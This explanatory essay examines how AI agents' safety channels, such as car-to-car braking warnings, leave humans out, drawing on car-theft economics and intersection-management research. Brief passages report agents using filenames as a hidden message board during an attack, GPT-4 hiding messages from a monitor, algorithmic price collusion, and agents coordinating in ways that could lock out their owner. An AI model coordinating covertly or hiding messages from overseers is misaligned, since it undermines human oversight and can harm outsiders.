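# Keeping Humans Protected When AI Agents Coordinate Safety Among Themselves

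## Machine-only safety channels and what it means to be left out

A machine-only channel is a means of communication between AI agents that humans cannot receive, read or act on in time. Agents increasingly use these channels for safety, either to warn one another of hazards or to agree on which of them will give way. The channels matter most in a mixed population, where humans and AI agents act in the same space and can be harmed by each other's actions. Examples include a motorway with some self-driving cars, the air above a city where drones and helicopters both fly, and an office where software agents answer some of the email.

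The protective benefit of a safety message is the amount by which it lowers someone's risk of harm. Agents on the channel receive this benefit, but the people around them may not. Few researchers have studied this problem in general terms, although engineers, regulators and economists have each encountered parts of it.

Road vehicles are a familiar example. According to *45.000 fewer crashes. It starts with a signal* (2025), an article from CARIAD, the Volkswagen group's software company, 2.3 million Volkswagens have left the factory with equipment that can warn a driver of trouble ahead. When a car brakes hard, or breaks down just past a bend, it radios the cars behind it, and a warning appears on their dashboards before their drivers can see the hazard. The range is up to 800 metres, according to Volkswagen's *A milestone for greater road safety*. A cyclist coming round the same bend gets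 no warning, though Volkswagen says bicycles could join the network in the future.

Many aircraft broadcast their position by radio, a practice called electronic conspicuity. A drone with a receiver can avoid a helicopter that its cameras have not detected, but the receiver does not help it avoid a paraglider who carries no transmitter. The paraglider is left out by not sending a signal, rather than by not receiving one as the cyclist was.

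Software agents have begun to do something similar with text. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies of AI agents running on live email and chat accounts, a researcher separately asked two agents to move a file. One refused and the other complied. When the agents later posted summaries of their work in a shared chat channel, the one that had refused told the other that the request was social engineering, a con meant to gain access to a system, and the two agreed to be more careful. According to the project's website (Bau Lab, 2026), nobody had instructed them to do this. The agents' owner could read the exchange, so the channel was not strictly machine-only, but the warning would not have reached anyone else who had received the same request.

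### One braking warning, from detection to action

The road case is the easiest to examine because the car industry has published the details. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Triggering Conditions and Data Quality Dangerous Situation* (2019) specifies when a car must send an emergency-braking warning and what the warning contains. The consortium had 12 vehicle manufacturers among its members at the time.

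The car sends a warning when its own electronics request the emergency brake light. Manufacturers may also use an alternative trigger, which requires the car to be travelling above 20 km/h and to have been slowing at more than 7 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Braking that hard for half a second cuts the car's speed by about 13 km/h, so ordinary braking at a traffic light does not qualify. A human is still involved at this first stage, since the warning covers emergency braking by the driver. A related service covers braking that the car starts by itself.

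Next the software encodes the event with cause code 99, for a dangerous situation, and sub-cause code 1, for emergency brake lights. It adds the time, the car's position, speed and heading, the path it has just followed and, where known, the type of road. It includes the lane only if a sensor such as a camera or radar has identified it. A grade from 0 to 3 records how the car detected the event, so a receiver can judge how much to trust the report.

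The car then transmits to a circle around itself with a radius of under 500 metres. On a road with a physical barrier between directions, it marks the message as relevant only to traffic coming up from behind. Each message stays valid for two seconds, and the car sends an updated one every tenth of a second while the hard braking lasts. When the braking ends, the car stops sending updates and the last message expires, with no all-clear sent.

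Under the international standard for these systems (ISO, 2020), the receiving car checks whether the braking car is within a region that matters to it and determines whether to alert its driver. If it doesn't alert the driver, the driver never learns that the message existed.

What happens next varies. ISO provides for an alert and leaves the braking to the driver. Some Volkswagens with the optional Travel Assist can slow down automatically for the end of a queue before anyone inside can see it. A presentation by ScooterLab (2026), a research project at the University of Texas at San Antonio, reduces the sequence to transmit, assess and warn, with "warn" covering both alerting the driver and taking control of the car.

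Humans are left out of this sequence at different points. The cyclist and the driver of an older car are left out at transmission because they cannot receive the radio signal. The driver of a car with a receiver cannot read the coded message either, but is included again when a warning lights up on the dashboard. If the car slows by itself, its driver is protected without taking any part in the sequence.

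The driver of the older car still has ordinary brake lights to go by, and the radio message would add little to them if the braking car were directly ahead. ISO sees a significant benefit where another vehicle hides the brake lights of the one braking hard. If there is a lorry in between, for example, the message may be the only warning the driver behind it could get.

### The worry about people outside the cooperating set

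The AI literature has given some brief attention to people in the position of that second driver, stuck behind the lorry with no receiver. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a field of research on how people and machines can find ways to improve their joint welfare. One of its opening examples is a self-driving car that has spotted debris on the road and needs to tell the "(AI) drivers behind it". The example doesn't mention human drivers heading for the same debris. Their situation better fits a later chapter on what could go wrong, where the first entry is that greater skill at cooperation "may harm others who are excluded from the cooperating set".

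That chapter's examples are criminals who trade on the dark web, bidders who rig an auction, interest groups that work together to extract money from everyone else, and a country whose growing unity endangers its rivals. In most of them, the insiders gain because the outsiders lose. With braking warnings, however, a car that receives the warning gains nothing if a car that doesn't receive it crashes, and would usually be safer if both received it. Nobody has a motive to keep others out, which should make the problem easier to fix but also makes it easier to overlook, because nobody appears to have done anything wrong.

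Dafoe and colleagues' baseline hypothesis is that large, broadly distributed gains in the ability to cooperate tend to leave the world better off. Their main argument is that cooperation helps the cooperators by definition, while harm to outsiders is a second-order effect and so will often be smaller in total. They add that when everybody gets better at coercion, the gains tend to cancel out, and that in both biology and human history, large cooperative structures seem to have done better than small parasitic ones.

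The hypothesis depends heavily on the words "broadly distributed". A channel that only a tenth of road users can hear doesn't meet that condition, and the hypothesis gives little reason for reassurance about the years before it does. The argument is also about totals, and the total number of crashes on a road can fall while one cyclist's chance of being in one rises. Dafoe and colleagues call for research into when the harms of exclusion outweigh the gains, which they treat as an open question. They base their case on reasoning and historical analogy and have no measurements of safety messages.

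### What counts as exclusion

Dafoe and colleagues wrote of harm to outsiders. Harm normally means ending up worse off than before, but someone can also end up worse off than the agents without losing anything. These two outcomes are easy to confuse, and some invented numbers help to distinguish them.

Suppose that every driver on a certain road has a 10-in-a-million chance per trip of running into the vehicle ahead. Some cars then join a warning channel, and their risk falls to 6. The risk for a driver without the channel might stay at 10. It might fall to 9 because the cars nearby now brake earlier and more gently. This is spillover, a protective benefit to people outside the channel. Or it might rise to 12 because cars that stop sooner leave an unwarned driver less room. This is shifted harm, risk that outsiders bear because insiders have avoided it. The driver is worse off than before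 only at 12, but in all three cases is left with a higher risk than the cars on the channel.

Exclusion is the broader idea. A person is excluded when they go without a protective benefit that exists for a danger they face and could be supplied in usable form at reasonable cost. Suppose a cheap receiver would have reduced the driver's risk from 10 to 6. If the risk stays at 10, the driver is excluded but not harmed. If it falls to 9, the driver is partly excluded, having received one point of a possible four-point reduction.

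Each part of the definition rules out some cases. The person must face the danger, so a warning about ice on a mountain pass excludes nobody who is at home. The benefit must exist, so nobody is excluded from a warning system that no one has built. It must be possible to supply the benefit in a form the person can use, and a pedestrian without a device can't use a coded radio message. Finally, the cost must be reasonable, a vague condition that no formula will make precise. A receiver that costs a few euros meets it and one that costs more than the bicycle it is mounted on does not, but many prices in between are open to argument.

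Being left out depends on how much the channel reduces one person's risk compared with how much it could reduce another's. A difference in risk alone is not enough. Cyclists were more exposed than people in cars long before cars could communicate by radio, because they have no steel around them. The definition also does not establish whether anyone is to blame.

### Five barriers

A benefit can fail to reach someone for at least five reasons, which call for different remedies.

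The plainest reason a vehicle is left out is that it lacks the equipment. The Maryland State Highway Administration's planning sheet, *Emergency Electronic Brake Lights (EEBL)*, lists as a pitfall that both vehicles need the technology. Few pairs of cars will therefore be able to exchange warnings in the early years. If the penetration rate, the share of vehicles on the road with the technology, is 10% and cars mix at random, the chance that a given pair can exchange a warning is one in a hundred. At 50%, it is one in four. Volkswagen sells the warning system as an option on eight models and fits it as standard on one, but a car with all the hardware still takes no part until its main user switches the system on in a menu.

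Permission is a barrier when a person has a suitable device but the channel's operator won't admit them. European car messages mostly avoid this barrier, since Volkswagen describes the exchange as open and standardised across manufacturers. But the online discussion site Moltbook is restricted to AI agents, and *Agents of Chaos* reports that 2.6 million of them registered within its first weeks. Such a restriction can stop people from receiving messages, sending them or both. A person who may read but not post can learn of a danger and still have no way to report one.

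The format of a message can also leave people out. Cause code 99 means nothing to a motorist, but a lookup table can turn it into a picture on a dashboard. Because the code is fixed, building the table is an afternoon's engineering work. Other machine languages are harder to translate. Dafoe and colleagues point out that machines talking to machines rely on shared background knowledge that people will not readily interpret. When agents work out their own signals by trial and error, the signals typically lack the structure of human language. There may be no dictionary from which to build a lookup table, so translating them could be a research problem.

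Speed is a barrier even for people who have the receiver and understand the message. A car at 108 km/h covers 30 metres every second. If its driver needs a second and a half to notice a warning, understand it and brake, the car will travel 45 metres in that time. A car that brakes by itself on the next update, a tenth of a second later, will travel only 3. Earlier warnings help, and one that reaches the driver from 500 metres away leaves more than 16 seconds at that speed. People run out of time much sooner than AI agents do, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) observes that time can limit communication among agents too, when they must make a snap decision before all the information has got through.

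Even when nothing else keeps people out of a safety channel, their limited attention can. A person couldn't use ten updates a second from every hard-braking car nearby, which is one good reason for ISO's receiving system to filter them first. Volkswagen's cars can turn down the music when an emergency vehicle approaches. Dafoe and colleagues note that a self-driving car would benefit from knowing whether a fast-walking pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it. People can also be overwhelmed by conversations that are open to them. Hammond and colleagues mention an online forum whose owners added AI bots to enrich the discussion, but the bots talked among themselves and sidelined the human members. No one was harmed, but a safety notice posted among the bots' messages would have been easy to miss.

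A person can face more than one barrier at once. A warning app would give pedestrians the equipment they lack, but it would also create an attention problem because the phone was already distracting them.

### Collusion, unequal access to agents, and unreadable channels

Exclusion overlaps with three better-known concerns about groups of AI agents. The remedies differ, so it is worth keeping them apart.

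Hammond and colleagues say collusion usually means secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others. For AI, they widen the term to cover any unwanted cooperation between systems, partly because it can be hard to say that a pricing algorithm intends anything. Their standard example is the German petrol market. After filling stations adopted price-setting algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in places with two competing stations, and drivers paid the difference. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a more recent case in which OpenAI agents, during an attack on the company Hugging Face, used filenames inside a compromised package manager (a tool for distributing software) as a hidden message board.

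Braking warnings exclude people even though they are public, deliberate and welcome. The remedy for collusion is to obstruct the agents' cooperation, for instance by rewording their messages to remove hidden content. Obstructing a warning channel would take protection away from those who have it without protecting anyone else. Exclusion calls instead for giving more people access. A scheme could involve both collusion and exclusion if fleet operators secretly agreed on manoeuvres that pushed risk onto other traffic.

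*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) examines the differences in power and outcomes that arise when people have unequal access to AI agents, or have agents that differ in quality and number. It distinguishes between whether an agent is available to someone and whether that person can really use it, given the price, language and skill required. The same distinction applies to machine-only safety channels, because someone can own a receiver without being able to benefit from it.

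But protection doesn't always depend on having an agent. A pedestrian with an excellent AI assistant at home gets no more warning of a skidding car than one without, and someone who has never used an agent may be perfectly safe on a bus that brakes in time. Much of what worries Sharp and colleagues is competition, where one person's better agent out-negotiates another's. People don't normally compete for hazard warnings, since one more listener takes nothing from the rest.

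The last of the three is the channel that human overseers cannot inspect. Hammond and colleagues report a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4, a model long since superseded, passed hidden messages to another model, and an equally capable system monitoring them failed to detect the messages 26% of the time. This is a serious problem for overseers, but they are usually not the people in danger, and the two groups need different things. Engineers can look up every field of a European braking warning, but the cyclist still gets nothing from it. Self-driving buses might coordinate in a code that no engineer can read, and that coordination could still make everyone on the street safer.

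### Hard cases

A passenger asleep in a car that receives warnings and brakes by itself has no access to the channel in any ordinary sense. The passenger still isn't excluded, because the definition depends on whether the benefit reaches them, and it does when the car brakes. That benefit depends on other people's choices, though. If the car's owner never switched the system on, the passenger goes without it and probably doesn't know.

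Someone whose software assistant hears a warning is protected only if the assistant acts on it. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agent that had moved the file stopped complying with such requests after the other agent warned it, which protected its owner without the owner having to do anything. If it had stored the warning but kept complying, having an agent on the channel would not have protected the owner. An assistant can also act on a shared judgement that is poorly supported. In another of the paper's case studies, somebody wrote to the two agents claiming to be their owner and to have lost control of the real accounts. The agents rejected the claim, congratulated each other, and checked it by asking the account that had supposedly been stolen. The message was a test, but if it had been true, the agents' agreement would have locked out the person they were meant to serve.

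An open broadcast that comes too late is harder to classify. A warning in plain speech might reach every driver on the road one second before a crash. The drivers all have the equipment and permission to receive it, and they can understand it, but no human can react in time. Whether they are excluded depends on what else could have been done with that second. If other cars received the same signal and braked automatically in time, the warning could have been made useful to these drivers too, and the remaining question is how much that would cost. Automatic braking on a received signal may be a modest extra in a new car. Fitting it to a twenty-year-old hatchback may cost more than the car is worth, in which case the driver has fallen behind but isn't excluded in the strict sense. If no device could have helped in the time available, no one is excluded.

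The siren, an old technology that involves no AI, excludes deaf people because its warning comes only as sound. They face the same danger as the people who benefit from hearing it, and a flashing light or a vibrating phone could warn them at little cost. People can therefore be excluded from a channel built for humans and protected by one built for machines, as the sleeping passenger can be. The term "machine-only" describes how a channel's messages travel, so finding out who is safer as a result takes further work.

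The most awkward case is the person who turns down a free receiver. The definition literally applies, because the benefit exists and could be supplied, and the person goes without it. But in ordinary speech we would hesitate to call someone excluded if they had been invited in. Sharp and colleagues make the related point that some differences in the use of agents reflect an ethical or practical choice rather than a barrier. The literal reading is still more useful for counting who is at risk, because a person who refused a receiver is no safer than someone who was never offered one. The refusal matters a great deal, though, to whether the person has a complaint against whoever runs the channel.

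The answer there depends on what the person refused. Someone might turn down the receiver because it also reports their movements, but gladly take one that only receives warnings. If such a device is feasible at a reasonable cost, they have refused only the tracking and have yet to be offered the warnings on acceptable terms. A driver also hasn't declined warnings if the setting is off by default and they have never opened the menu that contains it.

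## How protecting some changes the risk of the rest

A channel that makes machines safer can also protect people outside it, shift harm onto them, or leave their risk unchanged, and all three can happen on the same road. The size of each effect depends on how often machines and humans meet, and a small model gives the exact relationship.

### A model of chance meetings

This illustrative model uses invented numbers. A share p of the population are machines on the channel, and the rest are humans without it. They meet at random in pairs, and each meeting carries some risk of harm. That risk is set to 1 for everyone before the channel exists, so a later risk of 0.8 is 20% lower.

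When two machines meet, the channel cuts the risk of each by e. When a machine meets a human, a fraction c of that cut carries over, so the risk of each falls by c times e, but shifted harm adds d to the human's risk. The channel does not reduce the risk when two humans meet.

A machine's next meeting is with another machine with probability p and with a human with probability 1 − p. Its average risk is therefore

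machine risk = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)(1 − ce) = 1 − pe − (1 − p)ce.

A human also meets a machine with probability p, which gives

human risk = p(1 − ce + d) + (1 − p) = 1 − pce + pd.

If 30% of the population are machines, then 9% of meetings are between two machines, 49% are between two humans, and 42% are between a human and a machine. The results below assume that the channel removes most of the risk between machines, with e at 0.8.

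| Case | Machine risk | Human risk | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Protection between machines only (c = 0, d = 0) | 0.76 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Half the protection carries over (c = 0.5, d = 0) | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Machines only, with shifted harm (c = 0, d = 0.1) | 0.76 | 1.03 | 0.95 |

When the channel works only between machines, humans are no worse off than before, but they are still excluded if someone could have protected them too at reasonable cost. When half the protection carries over, everyone gains, but machines gain more because the channel now helps them in every meeting and helps humans only in the 30% that involve a machine.

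With shifted harm, humans end up 3% worse off while average risk falls by 5%. Humans lose overall whenever d is larger than ce. With e at 0.8 and d at 0.1, an eighth of the protection would have to carry over to humans (c = 0.125) for them to break even. The penetration rate affects how much they lose, but not whether they lose.

Whether the population as a whole loses does depend on p. Dafoe and colleagues left open when the harm to outsiders outweighs the gains of those who cooperate. In this model, if nothing carries over, the harm is greater when p is below d/(d + e), or about 11% with these numbers. Below that level, so few machines meet each other that the extra accidents among humans outnumber the accidents the machines avoid. A channel could therefore do net harm in its first years and net good later, with no change in how it works.

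### Why machines might stop bothering with humans

Suppose carmakers could raise c from 0 to 0.5, perhaps by having each car flash its hazard lights at the traffic behind whenever it receives a warning. If machines make up 30% of the population, this would lower each machine's risk by 0.28 and each human's by 0.12. If they make up 90%, it would lower each machine's risk by 0.04 and each human's by 0.36. The reductions are equal, at 0.20, when the population is evenly split.

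The reversal happens because the change only helps when a human meets a machine. On a road full of machines, humans meet almost nothing but machines, while machines rarely meet humans. The machines' own reason to include humans therefore weakens as humans come to depend on being included.

How quickly this incentive fades depends on what the change costs. If every car needs an extra part, each part adds a seventh as much safety for its owner when machines are 90% of the population as when they are 30%. If the cost is one piece of software for the whole fleet, the relevant measure is the fleet's total gain, p(1 − p)ce, which rises until machines are half the population and then declines. At 90%, it is still a little under half its level at 30%. Either way, makers have more reason to agree to include humans in the middle years than near the end, when few people are left out.

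### Where the assumptions fail

Meetings on real roads aren't random. If machines have their own lanes or travel in convoys, they mostly meet each other. Suppose machines are still 30% of the population but 80% of their meetings are with other machines. With no carry-over, their risk falls to 0.36 instead of 0.76, while humans' risk stays at 1. Raising c to 0.5 would then reduce each machine's risk by only another 0.08, so separation weakens the incentive to include humans long before machines are in the majority. Separation also protects humans from shifted harm, since they rarely meet the vehicles that cause it.

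People don't start with equal risk either. A collision that dents a car can kill a cyclist and leave the car's occupants unhurt. In such encounters, the cyclist gets nearly all the benefit of a higher c. The carmaker's self-interest in a higher c, which looked strong at low penetration, may therefore never have extended to the people most at risk.

The model also assigns all of the shifted harm to the human, but in a rear-end collision the machine is hit too. If it bore the same extra 0.1, its risk in the table's last case would be 0.83 rather than 0.76, and its owner would have a reason to want the fault fixed. That incentive is weakest when a machine's manoeuvre causes a crash between other people and the machine itself isn't hit.

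Counting in pairs can understate spillover because a hazard can involve more than two parties. For example, one warned car that slows early may protect a whole queue behind it. The values of e, c and d also probably change with p. A crowded radio channel may work less well, while drivers may learn to anticipate how machines brake or may come to rely on them too much. Only crash studies can supply realistic values.

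Finally, the hazards in the model, such as a patch of ice, are not drawn to cars without receivers. A thief, however, can choose victims by looking for cars without locks. Economists have measured spillover and shifted harm most directly in car theft. This evidence does not involve AI, so it applies to machine-only channels by analogy.

### Hidden trackers

Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden inside a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. According to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), police recovered 95% of stolen cars that had the device, compared with roughly 60% of stolen cars overall.

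American cars with Lojack had nothing on them to show it. In a comment on Crooked Timber's *Lojack as a collective good* (2004), one buyer recalled asking the salesperson about a warning sticker. The salesperson replied that thieves who saw one would tear the car apart looking for the chip.

Ayres and Levitt (1997), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, saw that this secrecy made the device unusually useful for research. Because a thief can't tell which cars have it, installing it doesn't make the owner's car any less likely to be stolen than the one next to it. Any fall in an area's theft rate benefits everyone who parks there.

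The device needs the cooperation of local police, so it reached American cities one at a time, starting in Massachusetts in 1986. That allowed Ayres and Levitt to compare cities that had it with cities that did not yet. Their data covered the years 1981 to 1994 for 57 cities with more than 250,000 people, and included local economic conditions, policing and the age of the population, according to the teaching slides *Lojack*.

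Ayres and Levitt found that every three devices installed in a central city prevented about one theft a year. Thefts also fell in the rest of the state, though by less, and other crimes barely changed. In high-crime areas, the benefits to society of extra devices were as much as 15 times their cost, but the people who paid for them received less than a tenth of those benefits. They concluded that the market would supply far too few devices, and that insurers' discounts were too small to make up the difference.

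These effects are large for a device that only about 2% of cars had after five years on sale in an area, probably because a few people handle a lot of stolen cars. A chop shop, a garage that dismantles stolen cars for parts, might take in 50 a year, and one car with a transmitter is enough to lead the police there. If 3% of cars have the transmitter, *Lojack* gives a 78% chance that at least one of the 50 has it, and a 95% chance for a shop handling 100. NBER reports that the device had led to the break-up of 53 chop shops in Los Angeles alone.

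NBER also reports that after Lojack arrived, theft rates fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. These are before-and-after figures, so they also reflect any other changes that affected theft in those cities.

Car thefts were already falling in several places before Lojack, a tracking device for stolen cars, was introduced. Morgan, Shaw and colleagues (2016) checked when thefts had peaked in the ten American states that had Lojack by 1994, in a report for the British Home Office titled *Reducing criminal opportunity*. In four of them, thefts peaked before Lojack arrived. In Massachusetts, its first and strongest market, they peaked in 1975. In New York City, thefts had been falling sharply for three years before Lojack went on sale, and in Miami they kept rising for several years afterwards. Boston is more consistent with Lojack having reduced theft,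 because thefts there fell from 1986 while violent crime kept rising until 1991.

Morgan and colleagues conclude that Lojack may have helped reduce car theft in some areas, particularly Boston, but wasn't the only cause of the decline. Their test can show that Lojack didn't start the national decline, but it is too blunt to rule out that thefts would have been higher without the device. Ayres and Levitt's finding that Lojack reduced theft holds up better than their estimate of how much.

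### Protection that thieves can recognise

Ayres and Levitt contrasted the hidden transmitter they studied with deadbolts and barbed wire, which may simply send criminals to someone else's property. A bar locked across a steering wheel could likewise send a thief to the next car in the street.

In *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, Gonzalez-Navarro (2008) describes a thief who weighs the payment for delivering a stolen car against the effort of stealing it and the chance of being caught and jailed. If some cars carry a tracker and thieves can't tell which, every car becomes slightly less attractive to steal, so owners without trackers are protected too. If thieves know which cars have trackers, only those cars become less attractive, and the others become more attractive by comparison.

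Mexico provided a test with the same device. Ford had an exclusive deal to install Lojack free in certain new models in four states, and its dealers advertised which models had it. Thieves could therefore identify protected cars by their model, even though the transmitter was still just as well hidden.

*Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurers' theft records from 1999 to 2004 to compare each group of cars with its own earlier trend, because comparing protected states with unprotected ones would have been misleading if thieves were moving between them. Theft risk fell by 48% for the protected cars and rose by 52% for the same models in states without the programme. In the nearest states, within 320 kilometres, it rose by 156%. Theft risk for other models did not clearly change, which suggests that thieves were supplying a market for particular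 parts.

The programme prevented about 119 car thefts a year and caused about 22, so 18% of the reduction was offset by thefts of other cars. For owners of unprotected cars of the models thieves switched to, the risk rose by as large a proportion as it fell for owners of protected cars. The number of added thefts was small because there had been only 42 such thefts a year before the programme.

The 18% figure calls for some caution, because Gonzalez-Navarro's 2008 working paper, which used a different statistical model and a longer run of data, found that thefts in neighbouring states replaced most of those prevented. Both versions found that thefts rose in neighbouring states. Secrecy seems the most likely reason the same transmitter helped people without it in the United States and hurt them in Mexico, but the countries also differ in their police and their markets for stolen cars, so the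 comparison can't settle the cause.

Thieves can sometimes work out whether a car has a security device they can't see. Electronic immobilisers, which prevent a car from starting without its key, became compulsory on new cars in the European Union in 1998. They aren't visible from the pavement, but thieves in the Netherlands could tell roughly how old a car was from its number plate. They could also learn that the Peugeot 205, discontinued in 1998, never had an immobiliser as standard.

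van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, followed 24 models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008. Manufacturers had made the device standard in different years, which helped to separate its effect from that of a car's age. Theft risk was 72% lower for cars with an immobiliser. For older cars without one it was about 26% higher, although that estimate is imprecise. Allowing for both effects, van Ours and Vollaard put the net reduction at 46%, and the later published version, *The engine immobiliser*, puts it at 40%.

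Shifted harm doesn't usually cancel out the benefit. Morgan and colleagues describe a 1994 review of 55 studies of crime prevention, in which 33 found that some crime had moved elsewhere but none found that all of it had. In a 2009 review of 102 evaluations, 26% found that crime had moved and 27% found that the benefits had spread to others. But most of this research covered only the surrounding area, and would have missed thefts moving to another state, as they did in Mexico.

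The share of cars that are protected matters too. Morgan and colleagues estimate when half of all cars had immobilisers in seven places, including Australia, Canada and Sweden. Over the next five years, recorded thefts fell by 34% to 46% in all seven. Before that point, the trends varied, and in Australia thefts kept rising until 2001. Morgan and colleagues think thieves could still find enough unprotected cars, and that other pressures were also pushing crime up.

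Western Australia dealt with this by reducing the number of unprotected cars. From 1999, anyone buying a used car less than 25 years old had to have an immobiliser fitted. By 2008, the cars stolen most often in the state were under five years old, while nationally they were still 15 to 19 years old. Older cars were no longer the easy target there, though thefts in the state were already falling, so the rule can't account for the whole decline.

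The car theft example fits some machine-only channels better than others. A fraudster whom one group of software agents has learned to recognise can target someone else, much as the car thieves in Mexico moved on to other states. Braking warnings involve no adversary, so any harm they shift would have to come from how vehicles move around each other.

### Safety channels as club goods

LoJack's buyers paid for protection that mostly went to other people. Economists would call that benefit a public good, because one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept out. A sandwich is the opposite on both counts. In *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), James Buchanan set out to explain the goods in between, such as a swimming pool that many families share but can close to outsiders.

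These are club goods, which Fraser and Hollander's *On Membership in Clubs* describes as shared facilities that people can be excluded from and that are prone to congestion, such as trunk roads and the telephone system. In an introduction to Buchanan's work, Essential Scholars (2023) explain that the best number of members varies from one club good to another. A library suits the people who live nearby, while national defence works better with a much larger group.

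A safety channel can be a club good, because many agents can use the same warning but an operator can encrypt it or charge for access. Each transmitter takes up some of the radio band, so the channel can become congested and it may be best to limit the number of transmitters. Listening takes up none of the band, so as long as receivers are cheap, it is best for everyone who could use the warning to receive it. An operator that charges listeners as well as senders will turn away people it could have protected at almost no extra cost.

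A message on a safety channel can be a club good even when its effects reach everyone on the road. What the channel's members do may make people outside it safer or less safe, whereas families outside a swimming club only miss the swim.

An operator that relies on subscriptions does best when life outside the channel is dangerous, even if it never intended to make it so. In the model with 90% machines, if no protection carries over, joining the channel cuts a human's risk from 1 to 0.28, a reduction of 0.72. If half of the protection carries over, the risk outside is already down to 0.64, and joining reduces it by only 0.40. With shifted harm of 0.1 and no carry-over, joining would reduce it by 0.81.

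Gonzalez-Navarro noticed the same pattern in car theft. Protection that pushes crime into the next district creates customers there, so a company could profit by expanding one area at a time. In the United States, secrecy protected everyone, but too few people bought the device. Mexico's open approach put it in more cars but harmed owners elsewhere. Ford's protected models gained no market share, however, and the company cancelled the programme in 2006 to save money.

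## Delay for human drivers on roads designed for connected vehicles

Traffic researchers have spent two decades designing junctions and lanes for connected automated vehicles, which drive themselves and exchange messages with other vehicles or roadside equipment. Some of their studies measure how long human drivers have to wait as a result. These delays are a closer comparison for machine-only channels than car theft is.

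Waiting an extra minute at a red light delays a driver but does not put them in more danger. These studies are therefore only an analogy for exclusion, though they do show how designers divide the gains when only some vehicles can use the channel. Nearly all of them are also simulations that model the human drivers in software.

### Booking a path through a junction

In the best-known design, described by Dresner and Stone (2007) in *Sharing the Road*, a program called the intersection manager runs the junction. As a car approaches, its software sends the manager a request for space to cross at a particular time. The request includes the car's identity and size, its expected arrival time and speed, and which way it will turn, according to Vasirani and Ossowski (2012), in *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks*.

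The manager treats the junction as a grid, 24 squares by 24 in the experiments. It simulates the car's path to work out which squares the car would occupy at each moment. If no other car has reserved any of those squares for those moments, the manager reserves them for the car and sends a confirmation. Otherwise it refuses, and the car must send another request later. When two cars request the same square for the same time, the earlier request gets it. No car may enter without a reservation or hold more than one.

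Reservation systems work extremely well in simulation if every car is automated. Dresner and Stone (2006), in *Human-Usable and Emergency Vehicle–Aware Control Policies for Autonomous Intersection Management*, found that a junction using one could take five or six times as much traffic as one with ordinary lights before queues grew without limit. The survey *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* (2020) describes a simulation of downtown Austin in which replacing every signal with a reservation system cut total travel time by more than half. It also describes weaknesses in the first-come rule, under which a road with more lanes gets more than its share because more of its cars are at the front and able to request a reservation, and one car from a side street can break up a convoy on the main road.

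A human driver cannot send the request or receive the answer, and would struggle to arrive at the reserved time. The simulator moves in steps of a fiftieth of a second, in which a car at the speed limit travels half a metre. The basic design gives humans no other way to cross the intersection. If it had lights, they would always be red, and Dresner and Stone acknowledge that a human driver would be stuck there indefinitely.

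One solution is to show human drivers the intersection manager's instructions on a screen, as Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2022) propose in *Unsignalized Intersection Management Strategy for Mixed Autonomy Traffic Streams*. But their design assumes that every car has a radio unit, that no message is late or lost, and that drivers follow the route they have declared.

### Bringing back the traffic lights

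Dresner and Stone instead kept traffic lights for humans and let automated cars use the gaps. When a car sends a request, the manager checks what colour the car's light will be when the car arrives. It grants the request if the light will be green and refuses if it will be yellow. If the light will be red, the manager simulates the path as before, but treats every square that a car with a green light might use as taken. An automated car can therefore cross on red whenever its path is clear, much as American drivers may turn right on red. Pedestrians and cyclists would press a button, although the 2006 version had not implemented this.

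The space left for reservations depends on the pattern of the lights. In one pattern, all three lanes from one direction get a green light together, then the next direction does. Automated cars facing a red light can do little except turn right. In the other, only one lane at a time gets a green light. That frees most of the junction for reservations, but each human driver has to wait for 11 other lanes. If each green lasted 10 seconds, a driver who had just missed one would wait 110 seconds for the next, compared with 30 seconds under the first pattern.

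Dresner and Stone tested the first pattern with equal numbers of human and automated drivers. The humans waited slightly longer than the automated cars but no longer than they would have at ordinary lights. Their wait could be slightly shorter than at ordinary lights, because an automated car that crosses on red lets the human behind it move up the queue.

The researchers reserved the one-lane pattern for traffic that is less than 10% human. In a test with 5% human drivers, the pattern cut the average delay sharply, but the humans waited much longer than average. In light traffic, they waited longer than they would have at ordinary lights. In heavy traffic, they waited less, because ordinary lights could not have handled the volume.

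Average delay therefore fell at every stage of the transition, but human drivers in light traffic ended up worse off than at the start. Dresner and Stone (2006) call this "a high price to human drivers", but argue that the benefit to the other 95% of vehicles far outweighs it. The designers have the least reason to accommodate human drivers when few remain, as in the model of chance meetings.

As a remedy, Dresner and Stone suggest in the same paper that the lights could stay red until the junction detects a human driver, then turn green for that lane alone. They say this would be much more equitable, and it would also help the automated cars stuck behind the human. Their example of a detector is a transmitter in the human's car, but a driver without one would still face a permanent red light. A sensor in the road would avoid that.

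### What average delay conceals

Dresner and Stone's mixed design does little for traffic as a whole until about 90% of vehicles are automated, according to *Courteous Behavior of Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections via Reinforcement Learning* (2021). One reason is that it closes the squares in front of a green light even when nobody is driving over them. *A Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles at Intersections* (Sharon and Stone, 2017) addressed this with a hybrid protocol that lets an automated car cross on red as long as nobody is using the conflicting right of way. The protocol reduced delay for automated vehicles even when they made up only 1% of traffic, but that result doesn't cover delay for the human drivers who made up the rest.

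In *Intersection Management Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles*, Parks-Young and Sharon (2022) adapted the hybrid protocol to work with signals that adjust their timing to the traffic. Their accompanying *Technical Report* covers simulations of three real junctions in Utah, based on vehicle counts from a Friday in March 2019, and gives the average delay for all vehicles together.

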